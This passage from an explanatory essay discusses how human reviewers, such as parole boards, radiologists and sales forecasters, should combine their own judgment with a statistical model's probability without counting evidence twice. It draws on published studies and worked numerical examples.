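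This calculation avoids double counting without anyone having to list the factors. Suppose the reviewers had worried about those 150 men only because of their long arrest records. The model already accounts for those records, so about 30 of the 150 would have had a violent arrest, and the ratio would have been 1. The 12 extra arrests in the table come from something the model leaves out or gives too little weight.

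The method also works when the model already reflects the reviewer's suspicion, as with the test orders that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues studied. If a doctor's worry has already raised a patient's score through the tests she ordered, the records will show that her worry adds little to the prediction among patients with the same score.

However, the men need to have nearly the same score. If the board groups men at 10% with men at 30%, a worry can look informative only because reviewers worry more about men with higher scores, just as poor conduct looked like a stronger predictor than it was across all prisoners.

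Small numbers are a more common problem. If the board has worried about 15 men in the past and four of them had a violent arrest, the rate is 27%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 52%. That range includes the threshold, so the board can't settle the case from its records.

Reviewers also differ. The 150 worries might have come from two people who each saw half of the men.

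| | Worried about | Violent arrests among them | Rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50 of 250 | 22 | 44% | 3.1 |
| Reviewer B | 100 of 250 | 20 | 20% | 1 |

A's worry is nearly enough to justify refusal by itself, while B's has no predictive value, so the shared ratio of 1.56 is wrong for both. But the board shouldn't fully trust the separate figures either, since A's rests on 50 men. A sensible compromise is to start from the shared ratio and move towards each reviewer's own as her record grows.

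The ratio also goes out of date when the model changes. If many worries were about threats and the board adds threats to its model, a worry will add less to the model's prediction, and a board that keeps using 1.56 will count the threats twice. The ratio can also become outdated if reviewers start seeing the model's score before writing their notes, or if they learn that the notes affect the decision. The board also sees outcomes only for the men it releases, which can distort the records.

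Finally, the ratio for a worry is an average over everything that worries reviewers. Suppose the reviewer is worried about this man, and the board has already counted his threat and his conduct. Multiplying by all three ratios gives 0.25 × 2 × 1.2 × 1.56 = 0.93, or 48%, and he stays in prison. But if she is worried because of the threat and the conduct, the probability should stay at 37.5%. Few boards will have enough records of men who had made threats and behaved badly to measure what a worry adds in such cases, so the board should leave the worry out unless she can give a separate reason for it.

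### Translating words into probabilities

A board without records might look up the reviewer's words in a published table of probabilities. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three such tables, in which "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO.

People don't use words as the tables prescribe. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of how laypeople understand such words or whether they prefer numbers. Study averages ranged from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common". European rules for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01–0.1% of cases, but laypeople's pooled estimate for the word was 10%, at least 100 times as high.

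Experts also disagree about what probability words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 19 of Scotland's 24 professional avalanche forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "likely". The answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten forecasters gave 50 or less. For "very likely", the answers ranged from 28 to 90. All 19 work for the same service and use these terms in the same forecasts.

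Ebert and colleagues suggest that some forecasters may avoid calling even a 10% chance of an avalanche "unlikely" because an avalanche can kill. If so, their choice of word reflects both the probability and how bad the outcome would be. A psychologist may likewise call a violent arrest "likely" at 20% because she thinks the risk is too great to take. A board that translated her "likely" as 66–90% would greatly overestimate the probability she had in mind.

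The number people attach to a word also depends on how researchers ask for it. Ebert and colleagues randomly assigned members of the public to different question formats. Those who were asked how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche gave lower figures for all three words in the survey than those who were asked for a percentage chance.

Giving readers the official table helps only a little, according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. People who had the table still interpreted the climate panel's terms in ways that didn't match it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that writers often ignore such guidelines. One format they tested puts the range next to the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". If a psychologist is willing to do that, the board can use the numerical range instead of the word.

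A board could instead ask each reviewer what she means by "likely" and keep a separate table for her. Literature reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses such words fairly consistently, even though people differ, but other studies cast doubt on that consistency. The table would also record only what she means by the word, so the board would need to check past outcomes to learn how often she is right when she uses it.

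"High risk" may also mean high compared with other prisoners. A 20% risk is twice the base rate, so a psychologist who calls a man at 20% high-risk may be agreeing with the model. Even a perfect translation of the label into a number would give the board only an overall probability, which it would still have to pool with the model's.

### Structured professional judgment

Forensic psychologists reach a rating in a more disciplined way, called structured professional judgment. The assessor works through the factors listed in a published guide, then gives a summary rating of low, moderate or high, without having to add up points. One widely used guide, the HCR-20, has 20 factors in three groups, covering the person's past (historical), his recent mental state and behaviour (clinical), and his likely circumstances and plans (risk management).

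*Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* tested it on 100 patients whom courts had found not guilty because of a mental disorder and who had since returned to the community. The summary ratings significantly predicted violence. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Assessors therefore agreed much more than they would by chance, but two of them could still rate the same patient differently.

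For a board that already has a model, the guide has a clear advantage over an unexplained worry because everyone can see which factors the assessor considered. Many of the historical factors will overlap with the model's inputs. The clinical and risk-management factors are more likely to add new information, since the parole model's inputs don't include the man's state of mind or where he will live. But the assessor weighs all 20 factors together, so a "high" rating may still be based mostly on his past.

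Critics of these ratings point out that readers can't tell from "high" how many people with that rating become violent. *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (Hilton, Carter and colleagues, 2008) contrasts the valid numbers that statistical instruments provide with forensic clinicians' preference for terms like "high risk". A board can calculate the missing rates from its own records. Suppose an assessor rated 500 men whose predicted probability from the model was 20%.

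| Rating | Men | Violent arrests | Rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 26 | 13% | 0.6 |
| Moderate | 200 | 40 | 20% | 1 |
| High | 100 | 34 | 34% | 2.1 |

Here a rating of "moderate" leaves the model's probability unchanged, although it sounds like a mild warning. A rating of "high" is informative, but its ratio is below the break-even ratio. These invented figures apply only to men whose predicted probability is 20%. A study of patients in general can't provide such figures, because its ratios would include the effect of factors the model already uses, as the overall ratio for poor conduct does.

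### Feeding ratings into a model

In *Risk Stratification in Primary Care*, Ricci, Sachs and colleagues studied 47,940 patients of Oregon Health & Science University. Another of Epic's models estimated each patient's chance of an emergency visit or hospital admission within a year and converted it to a score from 0 to 4. In the second half of 2018, primary-care doctors and other clinicians reviewed the scores and could raise or lower each by one point. They left 85.7% unchanged, lowered 7.5% and raised 6.8%. The researchers then compared the original and adjusted scores with what happened in 2019.

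| Outcome in 2019 | AUC, original score | AUC, adjusted score | Share of cases with the top score, before and after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit | 0.684 | 0.689 | 13.6%, 14.9% |
| Hospital admission | 0.649 | 0.663 | 15.1%, 17.2% |
| Death | 0.721 | 0.753 | 20.2%, 26.2% |

The adjusted scores predicted all three outcomes better, though only slightly better for the two that the model was built to predict. Ricci and colleagues credit the clinicians' personal knowledge of their patients, which may be right, but two other things could also explain the improvement. First, every predicted chance from 20% to 59% was converted to a score of 3. The clinicians could see the percentage, so one who moved a patient at 58% up to a 4 would have improved on the score just by restoring information lost in rounding. Second, the clinicians were much more likely to raise the scores of older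 patients and of those on more than ten medicines. Age and number of medicines were both in the hospital's computers, and Ricci and colleagues recommend building such factors into future algorithms.

Of the patients whose scores clinicians lowered, 26% had at least one of the three outcomes, compared with at most 22% of all patients. Only a score above 0 can be lowered, so these patients probably had above-average risk to begin with, and their higher rate doesn't mean that the clinicians lowered the wrong scores. A fair test would compare these patients with others who had the same original score and kept it.

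Interviews with nine of the clinicians showed that they sometimes raised a score to get a patient extra help, whatever they thought of the risk. One saw no point in raising the score of a man whose admissions were for bowel obstructions the clinic could not prevent. Some of these adjusted scores would therefore mislead anyone who read them as estimates of risk.

A study at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia found the opposite. *Predictive Performance and Algorithmic Equity in a Comprehensive Primary Care Plus*, a conference poster by Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues (2022), examined 463,985 scores for 94,546 Medicare patients, predicting a hospital stay or emergency visit within six months. Clinicians' adjustments made the predictions worse for both Black and white patients. The Penn score ran from 0 to 15, so rounding may have removed less information for clinicians to restore, but this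 is a guess. In both studies, a clinician who raised a score might also have got the patient extra care that prevented a hospital stay, making a correct adjustment look like a mistake.

In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues put human judgment into the model. They call the result a centaur, after a style of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. They trained an algorithm to predict which transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using the records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, 23% of whom returned. They also asked 38 clinicians to estimate this risk and collected 125 ratings of 83 patients.

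That was far too few ratings to cover every patient, so they fitted a formula that imitates the clinicians:

imitated rating = −0.50 + 0.0023 × age + 0.0081 × body mass index + 0.0033 × creatinine + 0.0015 × average blood glucose + 0.016 if diabetic + 0.025 × HbA1c

A diabetic aged 60 with a body mass index of 30, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) of 1.5, average glucose of 150 and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 7 gets a rating of 30%. The researchers calculated this rating for every patient and added it to the algorithm's inputs.

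| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Imitated clinicians alone | 0.571 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.840 |
| Centaur | 0.864 |

An input that was barely better than chance by itself improved a good algorithm. It can't have added evidence, because every term in the formula was already in the algorithm's data, and the clinicians had seen only those data too. Dean and colleagues prove that, for an algorithm built as a weighted sum of terms, the gain depends on the part of the human rating that the same kind of model can't reproduce from the patient's data. If their algorithm had been a weighted sum of these variables, the imitated rating would have added nothing. Theirs was a collection of decision trees, which split patients on one variable at a time and can struggle to learn a weighted sum from limited data. The formula may have helped by supplying that sum directly. The gain could also be partly luck, since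 the test set was a quarter of the patients and so contained fewer than 100 readmissions.

Dean and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out clinicians' tacit knowledge. The parole board's equivalent would be a formula that predicts how worried a reviewer would be from a man's age and record. It might improve the model, but it would predict the same worry for two men with the same age and record, even if only one had made a threat.

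A board could instead add its reviewers' actual worries about past cases to the training data and retrain the model. This would extend the table of 500 men to every score, and an actual worry can reflect something the model has never seen. The reviewer's worry would then be one of the model's inputs, so if she raised the new score because the man worries her, she would be counting that worry twice.

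### The case against asking for numbers

Some assessors object that a percentage implies more precision than anyone has about one man. A strict reading of such a number would require assumptions that few people believe. *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* describes them: everyone belongs to one of several natural classes, each with its own probability of violence, and the instrument identifies the right class.

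The board has to decide about this man without knowing whether he is among the fifth of such men who are later arrested for a violent offense. Calling his risk "moderate" would leave the board just as uncertain and would hide how uncertain it is. A range conveys the uncertainty more honestly than a single number or a word. If a reviewer's worry puts his risk somewhere between 21% and 35%, everyone can see that the figure is rough and that the decision is the same across the range.

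The objection is stronger when a board makes a reluctant reviewer enter a percentage. She may put 60% because the form won't accept "worried", and the pooling formula will then treat it as if she had worked it out. A board with good records can instead let her say "worried" and base the number on what happened to the men who worried her before.

A demand for numbers can also hide moral reasons. If a member thinks the man hasn't served long enough, but can only enter a probability, he may enter 50%. His colleagues will then argue about risk when the disagreement is about punishment. Using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent this, as the psychiatrists' use of "dangerous" shows. The board can ask the member whether he expects violence and whether he has any other reason to refuse release. It can record the first answer as a worry or no worry, but should keep the second in the member's own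 words so that the man and his lawyer can respond to it.

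## How people combine the two when left to themselves

Few reviewers do any of these calculations. They look at the model's probability, think about what they know, and settle on a figure. Experiments with radiologists and sales forecasters show how that figure tends to differ from the correct one, and double counting explains only part of the difference.

### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

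Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and the rest worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. CheXpert, an AI system trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, estimated the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone. The radiologists always had the image, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history, which meant the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

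For each condition, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital had read the same cases, with the histories. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict.

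| | Without the AI's probabilities | With the AI's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without the history | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| With the history | 21.7 | 22.1 |

The history cut the error by about 4%. The AI's probabilities didn't cut it, and the small increases in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance.

That is odd, because the AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Most of them would have agreed with the panel more often by copying it. A formula that combined the AI's probability with the radiologist's unaided one reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information of their own. They also took some account of the AI, since the average gap between their figures and the AI's shrank by 18% when they saw its probabilities. Offering some of them a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

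The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a probability close to zero, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent. A weak AI can't explain the losses, because a radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would do no worse after seeing its prediction.

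### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their updating equation, in which *b* is the weight on the AI's evidence and *d* is the weight on the radiologist's own. This required readings of the same patient by the same radiologist with and without the AI, which they had for 68 radiologists. Thirty-three of them read each of 60 patients four times, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

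The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, which means the radiologists discounted their own evidence a little and the AI's a great deal. If the AI's prediction should have multiplied the odds by 4, they acted as if it multiplied them by only 1.4. If their own reading put the odds at 4, they treated them as 3.4.

The equation doesn't specify whether a radiologist judges the AI's probability on its own or in light of what she already thinks of the X-ray. The researchers fitted a version for each possibility, and a third in which she also considers the patient's other conditions. The last column shows the J-statistic, a standard measure of how badly each version fits, so lower values are better.

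| What the radiologist allows for when she reads the AI's probability | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: she treats it as independent of her own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Her own reading for this condition | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Her own readings and the AI's for all the conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The version in which the radiologist ignores the overlap fits the data far better, and statistical tests clearly favour it over each of the others. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates, which is especially hard to explain if they weren't ignoring the overlap. A radiologist who allowed for it would on average have lowered her estimate, even if she gave the AI too little weight.

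When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists revised their estimates downwards on average. This counts against a simpler explanation the researchers also considered, that radiologists only revise upwards because they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis.

### How ignoring overlap can reverse an update

In the laboratory, researchers can control how much information two sources share. In a 2019 article, the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann documented correlation neglect, the error of treating related sources as if they were independent. They used quantities with bell-shaped distributions, and in that setting the error makes people over-react to the information they receive.

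Suppose four computers each make a noisy estimate of the same number, and the estimates are 12, 8, 8 and 8. The best guess is their average, 9. But a player sees only the first estimate, 12, and three reports that each average it with one of the others, which are all 10. If she averages the four numbers she sees, she gets 10.5, because the first estimate has influenced every report. She could recover each of the other three estimates by doubling its report and subtracting 12. The arithmetic is simple, but she has to notice that it's needed.

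Ignoring the overlap with an AI's probability can cause a worse error than exaggeration. Suppose 1,000 patients have an X-ray, and the radiologist sees a shadow in 200 of them. Of those 200, 120 have the condition, so when she sees a shadow, she correctly estimates a 60% chance of the condition. The table shows how often the AI then gives exactly 40%.

| What the radiologist sees | AI gives 40%, condition present | AI gives 40%, condition absent | Likelihood ratio |
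|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow | 24 of 120 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0.5 |
| No shadow | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 7 of 784 (0.9%) | 14 |
| All patients | 26 of 136 (19%) | 39 of 864 (4.5%) | 4.2 |

A 40% from the AI is evidence for the condition across all patients, since most healthy patients get a much lower figure. But it is evidence against the condition in a patient with a shadow, because the AI has the same shadow in the image and usually gives more than 40% when the condition caused it. The correct probability for a patient with a shadow and a 40% from the AI is 24 out of 56, or 43%. A radiologist who multiplies her odds by 4.2 ends up at 86%. She raises her estimate because 40% is above the base rate, but she should lower it because 40% is less than she had reason to expect given the shadow.

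A radiologist with the measured weights would go from 60% to 68%, also in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight can't cause this by itself. A radiologist who underweights the AI, but allows for overlap and gives her own evidence full weight, moves in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing the AI's prediction never makes her worse off.

The researchers then sorted the unaided readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to each update.

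| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI, in percentage points | Change if radiologists had updated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not exaggerated | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, exaggerated | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The large gain in a quarter of the readings and the smaller losses in the rest cancel almost exactly, so the average barely moved. The pattern fits double counting well, but the fitted equation predicts changes of −1.8, +0.1 and +2.3, much smaller than the observed ones in the first two rows. The equation therefore leaves out something about how radiologists use the AI.

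### What the radiology results depend on

Radiologists may use the probability scale differently from one another, so that one person's 70% means what another calls 50%. When Agarwal and colleagues first corrected each radiologist's figures to match how often the panel found the condition, the two weights became 0.60 and 0.64. The radiologists then seem to cut both kinds of evidence about equally, and the special neglect of the AI has almost gone. The version that ignores overlap still fits better than its rivals, although its misfit rises from 3.3 to 93. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that radiologists double count than that they underrate the AI. (The researchers had registered their experiment in advance, but not this part of the analysis.)

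The claim that the AI beat 78% of the radiologists depends on the standard used to judge their readings. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the panel's judgment. When they used the average opinion of the other participants instead, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Neither standard is definitive. The specialists on the panel are more experienced, and a standard made from the participants' own readings naturally agrees with the participants more.

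The measured benefit of the history also depends on the standard. The panel had read the histories. The history cut the error by 1.4 points when the standard was participants who had also read it, but gave no benefit when the standard was participants who had seen only the X-ray. The history may still be useful, because a judge who hasn't read that a patient has a persistent cough can't reward someone for taking the cough into account. But some of the measured gain may come from the radiologists and the panel reading the same notes and being influenced by them in the same way.

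The finding that the AI gave no large benefit is more robust. For radiologists without the history, the AI's effect ranged from 0.6 points better to 1.9 points worse across six other measures of error.

CheXpert dates from 2019 and reads only X-rays, and the researchers leave open whether people would combine their own judgment with a generative AI system's output in the same way. A more accurate system should be given more weight than the radiologists gave this one, so underweighting it would lose more accuracy.

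Later researchers have mostly studied who gains from the AI. In this experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with it. Feiyang Yu and others reanalyzed the same data in 2024 and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who improves. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 replication with radiologists by Daniel Martin, in which those who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because a radiologist who knows when she tends to be wrong has a better idea of when to change her estimate, but the finding doesn't show whether she counts the image twice.

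### Giving each case to the person or the AI

If people combine the two badly, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI should handle each X-ray, given the AI's probability. They assumed a radiologist's time costs $10 a patient. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's probability.

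When the AI gives a probability near zero, radiologists do better with it than without it, but the AI alone does better still, and seeing its figures doesn't make them any faster. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than it does, but seeing its figure makes them worse. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, the best arrangement would instead be to show them the AI's probability in every case that reached them. The AI alone would then decide only 21% of cases, even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000.

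If a parole board copied this and let the model alone decide every case it put at 3%, nobody would read those men's files, including the file of one who made a threat last week. The radiology calculation has a similar problem, because it divides cases using only the AI's probability, and nothing in a patient's history can send a case back to a person. The researchers also warn that radiologists may change how they work once they know how the system assigns cases. Someone who gets only the cases where the AI was uncertain could work out that its probability was in the middle of the range, and would then roughly know the figure that the arrangement was meant to hide.

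### A constant weight

Sales forecasters make a mistake that is easier to see. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm, which sometimes lacked valuable information that the participants had. The researchers expected participants to use "naïve advice-weighting", averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's and using the same weights whether or not they knew anything the algorithm didn't.

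Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a forecaster always settles halfway between its figure and her own. For the first product, she has only the sales history that the algorithm used, interprets it less well, and estimates 120. Her final forecast is 110, when she should have stayed at 100. For the second, she also knows that a rival shop has just closed, and she correctly estimates 140. Her final forecast is 120, when she should have used 140. Any other fixed weight would improve one forecast only by worsening the other.

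The experiment confirmed this habit, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it turned those inputs into a forecast. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and adjust the algorithm's forecast only for information it lacked, which cut error by 34%. This is close to the advice for the parole reviewer, who should start from the model's 20% and adjust it only for the threat. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the extra guidance helps.

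The sales forecasters and the radiologists have more in common than the two descriptions suggest. When a radiologist ignores overlap, the AI's evidence is just its log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate (assuming the AI is calibrated). The fitted equation then becomes

log-odds with the AI = 0.26 × AI's log-odds + 0.88 × her own log-odds − 0.26 × base-rate log-odds

The base rate is the same for every patient with a given condition, so this is a weighted average with constant weights, except that they add up to 1.14 instead of 1. In both groups, the adjustment does not depend on how much of the person's evidence the model already has.

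Disclosing the model's inputs helped the sales forecasters more than the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues told every radiologist that the AI used only the X-ray, and each had to answer a true-or-false question about this correctly before starting. The radiologists still treated the AI's probability as independent evidence. A likely reason for the difference is that the forecasters' extra knowledge came as separate facts, which they could check against a list of inputs. A radiologist looks at the same picture as the AI, and knowing this doesn't tell her which parts of her impression the AI's probability already reflects. If that is right, a list of inputs should help a parole reviewer more with the threat, which is either on the list or not, than with her general feeling about a man's record.

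### Forecasting the effect of a promotion

Companies often forecast sales in two steps. Software predicts normal sales, and a person then adds the effect of any special offer or advertising campaign. The best guide to that effect is usually the average increase in past promotions. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, ran two experiments that gave forecasters this average, the software's forecast, and other figures and comments about the coming promotion. The extra material had either no predictive value or unknown predictive value, so the safest course was to stay with the average. The forecasters moved away from the average and misinterpreted the extra material.

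Some of that material can lead to double counting. If a celebrity will front the campaign, a forecaster may raise the forecast above the average for past promotions. But if some of those promotions also had celebrities, the average already includes part of the effect. Suppose 40% of past promotions had a celebrity and raised sales by 62%, while the others raised them by 42%. The overall average is 50%. A forecaster who knows that a celebrity adds 20 points may add all 20 to the average and predict 70%. The right figure is 62%, because the average already includes 8 of those points. If every past promotion had used a celebrity, the average would include the whole effect and no adjustment would be needed.

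The most recent promotion is another distraction. Suppose it raised sales by 80%, compared with the average of 50%. If the average already includes it, it is no reason to move at all. If it doesn't, the forecaster should weigh it by how reliable one promotion is:

weight on the latest promotion = uncertainty about the typical effect / (uncertainty about the typical effect + variation between promotions)

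Both quantities are variances. If the typical effect is uncertain by about 10 points and single promotions vary around it by about 30, the weight is 100/(100 + 900), or 10%, and the forecast should rise only to 53%. Fildes and colleagues point out, however, that companies mostly rely on the latest promotion.

*Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015), an earlier paper from the same research, gives more detail on how people used the material. They responded to how much information they had, though each extra item mattered less. The size and date of the last promotion influenced them, although neither should have. They seemed to weigh the encouraging comments against the discouraging ones instead of picking a single reason. Even so, they consistently predicted too small an effect.

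Double counting good news would make forecasts too high, so another error must be lowering them. One possibility is anchoring, in which people start from a given figure and don't adjust it enough. Suppose the software forecasts normal sales of 100 units and the last promotion sold 160. A forecaster who settles halfway between the two predicts 130, while the average increase of 50% implies 150. If normal sales were 120, the average increase would imply 180, but she would predict only 140. Her predicted increase would fall from 30% to 17%, although she has no reason to think the promotion will work less well. People may also give bad news more weight than good news, which would lower their forecasts.

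Whether people anchor on the software's figure may depend on how they are asked for a forecast. In a 1999 experiment by Goodwin and Fildes, participants saw the software's forecast of normal sales and had to enter their own. For periods with a promotion, they seemed to ignore the software's forecast completely. The 2015 paper suggests that asking people to adjust the forecast would draw more attention to it.

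### When one error hides another

The promotion forecaster can make both mistakes in one forecast. Suppose normal sales are 100 and the coming promotion has a celebrity, so the right forecast is 162. She anchors at 130 and adds the full 20 for the celebrity, which gives 150. She has counted 8 units twice and is still 12 too low. If a colleague persuades her to add only the 12 units not already counted, her forecast drops to 142, which is 20 too low. A company that looked only at her results would conclude that she underestimates the effect of celebrities.

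The radiologists' errors can offset each other in the same way. In the earlier example, the radiologist's own estimate is 60% and she sees an AI probability of 40%. On its own, the AI's probability would multiply the odds by 4.2, but how much it should change her odds depends on how much of the AI's evidence she has already used.

| Correct effect on her odds, given what she saw | Correct probability | If she ignores overlap but gives both full weight | If she ignores overlap and uses the measured weights |
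|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.5 | 43% | 86% | 68% |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 69% | 86% | 68% |
| Multiply by 4.2 | 86% | 86% | 68% |

With the measured weights she says 68% in every row, because her method doesn't adjust for the overlap. That is almost exactly right in the middle row, where she already has most of the AI's evidence and her heavy discount happens to allow for the overlap. In the bottom row the AI's evidence is all new, and she wastes most of it. In the top row she moves in the wrong direction, but not nearly as far as she would if she trusted the AI more.

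A hospital that sees its radiologists give the AI a weight of 0.26 might train them to rely on it more. If the training works and changes nothing else, the radiologists will say 86% in all three rows, which helps in the bottom row but does harm in the other two. Before telling people to trust a model more, a hospital or parole board needs to know how much of the model's evidence those people have already used.

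## Arranging the review so that each factor enters once

Teaching reviewers to weigh evidence better is slow, and a board may achieve more by changing the review procedure. It can choose what to ask a reviewer for, when she sees the model's probability, which parts of the file she reads, and what she passes on to the next person.

### Before or after the score

A reviewer who sees the model's 20% before making her own estimate may anchor on it. If she writes down her estimate first, the score can't influence it. But she has still read about the man's arrests, which the model also uses, so the board has to allow for that overlap when it combines the two figures.

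A figure the reviewer gives after seeing the model's score already partly reflects that score. Suppose she would have said 40%, but sees the model's 20% and settles on 30%. If the board then averages her 30% with the model's 20%, it gets 25%, which gives the model three-quarters of the weight when the board meant to give it half. The board should therefore treat a figure she gives after seeing the score as her final answer, and use pooling formulas only on figures she gave before seeing it.

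*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order of human and AI judgment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and said which of 33 findings were present. An AI system gave a confidence figure for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

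Reviewers who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who diagnosed first. Agreement was bound to be high because most findings are absent in most dogs. Flagged findings are more informative, and agreement on those was 71% and 65%, respectively. The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings just above and just below the 60% threshold.

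| AI's confidence | Radiologists who saw the AI first called it present | Radiologists who diagnosed first called it present |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

Only 13 points of the 28-point jump, from 20% to 48%, look like anchoring on the flag. The radiologists who diagnosed first also show a jump of 15 points, although they had made nearly all their diagnoses before any flag appeared and the AI was almost equally confident on both sides of the line.

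The order made little difference to accuracy, which was 91% for those who saw the AI first and 90% for those who diagnosed first. The study was too small to detect a gap of that size. The AI alone reached 94%, and calling every finding absent would have reached 93%. On findings that radiologists tend to agree about, those who saw the AI first diagnosed slightly better when it was right and slightly worse when it was wrong.

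The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and when they had disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time. A board that asks a reviewer for a blind figure and then invites them to reconsider may therefore get the same figure back. If the board wants to use both numbers, it should combine them itself.

Earlier experiments with laypeople, which Fogliato and colleagues review, had mixed results. Green and Chen found that people predicted slightly better when they recorded their own judgment before seeing the model's. Another experiment by Fogliato and others found no difference, and Buçinca and others found that people who judged first relied less on wrong advice.

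Before seeing the score, a reviewer could instead write down the facts that strike her, without estimating a probability. She then has no estimate to defend. The score also can't affect which facts she looks for, as it might if she saw a score of 20%, thought it too low, and went looking for bad signs. This order seems sensible to methodical reviewers and takes little effort, but Fogliato and colleagues did not test it.

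### Asking for an adjustment

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking a person how far an algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use. Companies usually ask for the person's own forecast, which they may then feed into the algorithm.

Their argument depends on random error. Someone who gives a whole forecast has to interpret facts the algorithm already has, and she does this inconsistently. The same sales history might suggest 95 units to her on Monday and 110 on Thursday, and that noise ends up in her forecast. If she gives only an adjustment, she doesn't have to work out what the shared facts imply.

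A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose the algorithm draws the right conclusion from the shared data, and private information typically moves sales by 20 units up or down. The company takes the person's adjustment, or subtracts the algorithm's forecast from hers to get an implied one. It then shrinks the result to allow for noise. With the best possible shrinking,

remaining error variance = *V* × *N* / (*V* + *N*)

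where *V* is the variance of the private information's effect (here 400) and *N* is the variance of the noise in the person's answer. An adjustment contains only her random error about the private information. A forecast also contains her random error about the shared data.

| Typical random error, shared data | Typical random error, private information | Final error if she gives a forecast | Final error if she gives an adjustment |
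|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

Without her help, the error would be 20. The table follows the pattern that Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove for their own models. Asking for an adjustment has no advantage when people are perfectly consistent. Its advantage grows with their random error about shared data and shrinks with their random error about private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

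The parole board's adjustment is a likelihood ratio, since multiplying the odds by 2 adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The board would ask how much more common such a threat is among similar men who go on to violence than among those who do not, rather than ask for the man's overall risk.

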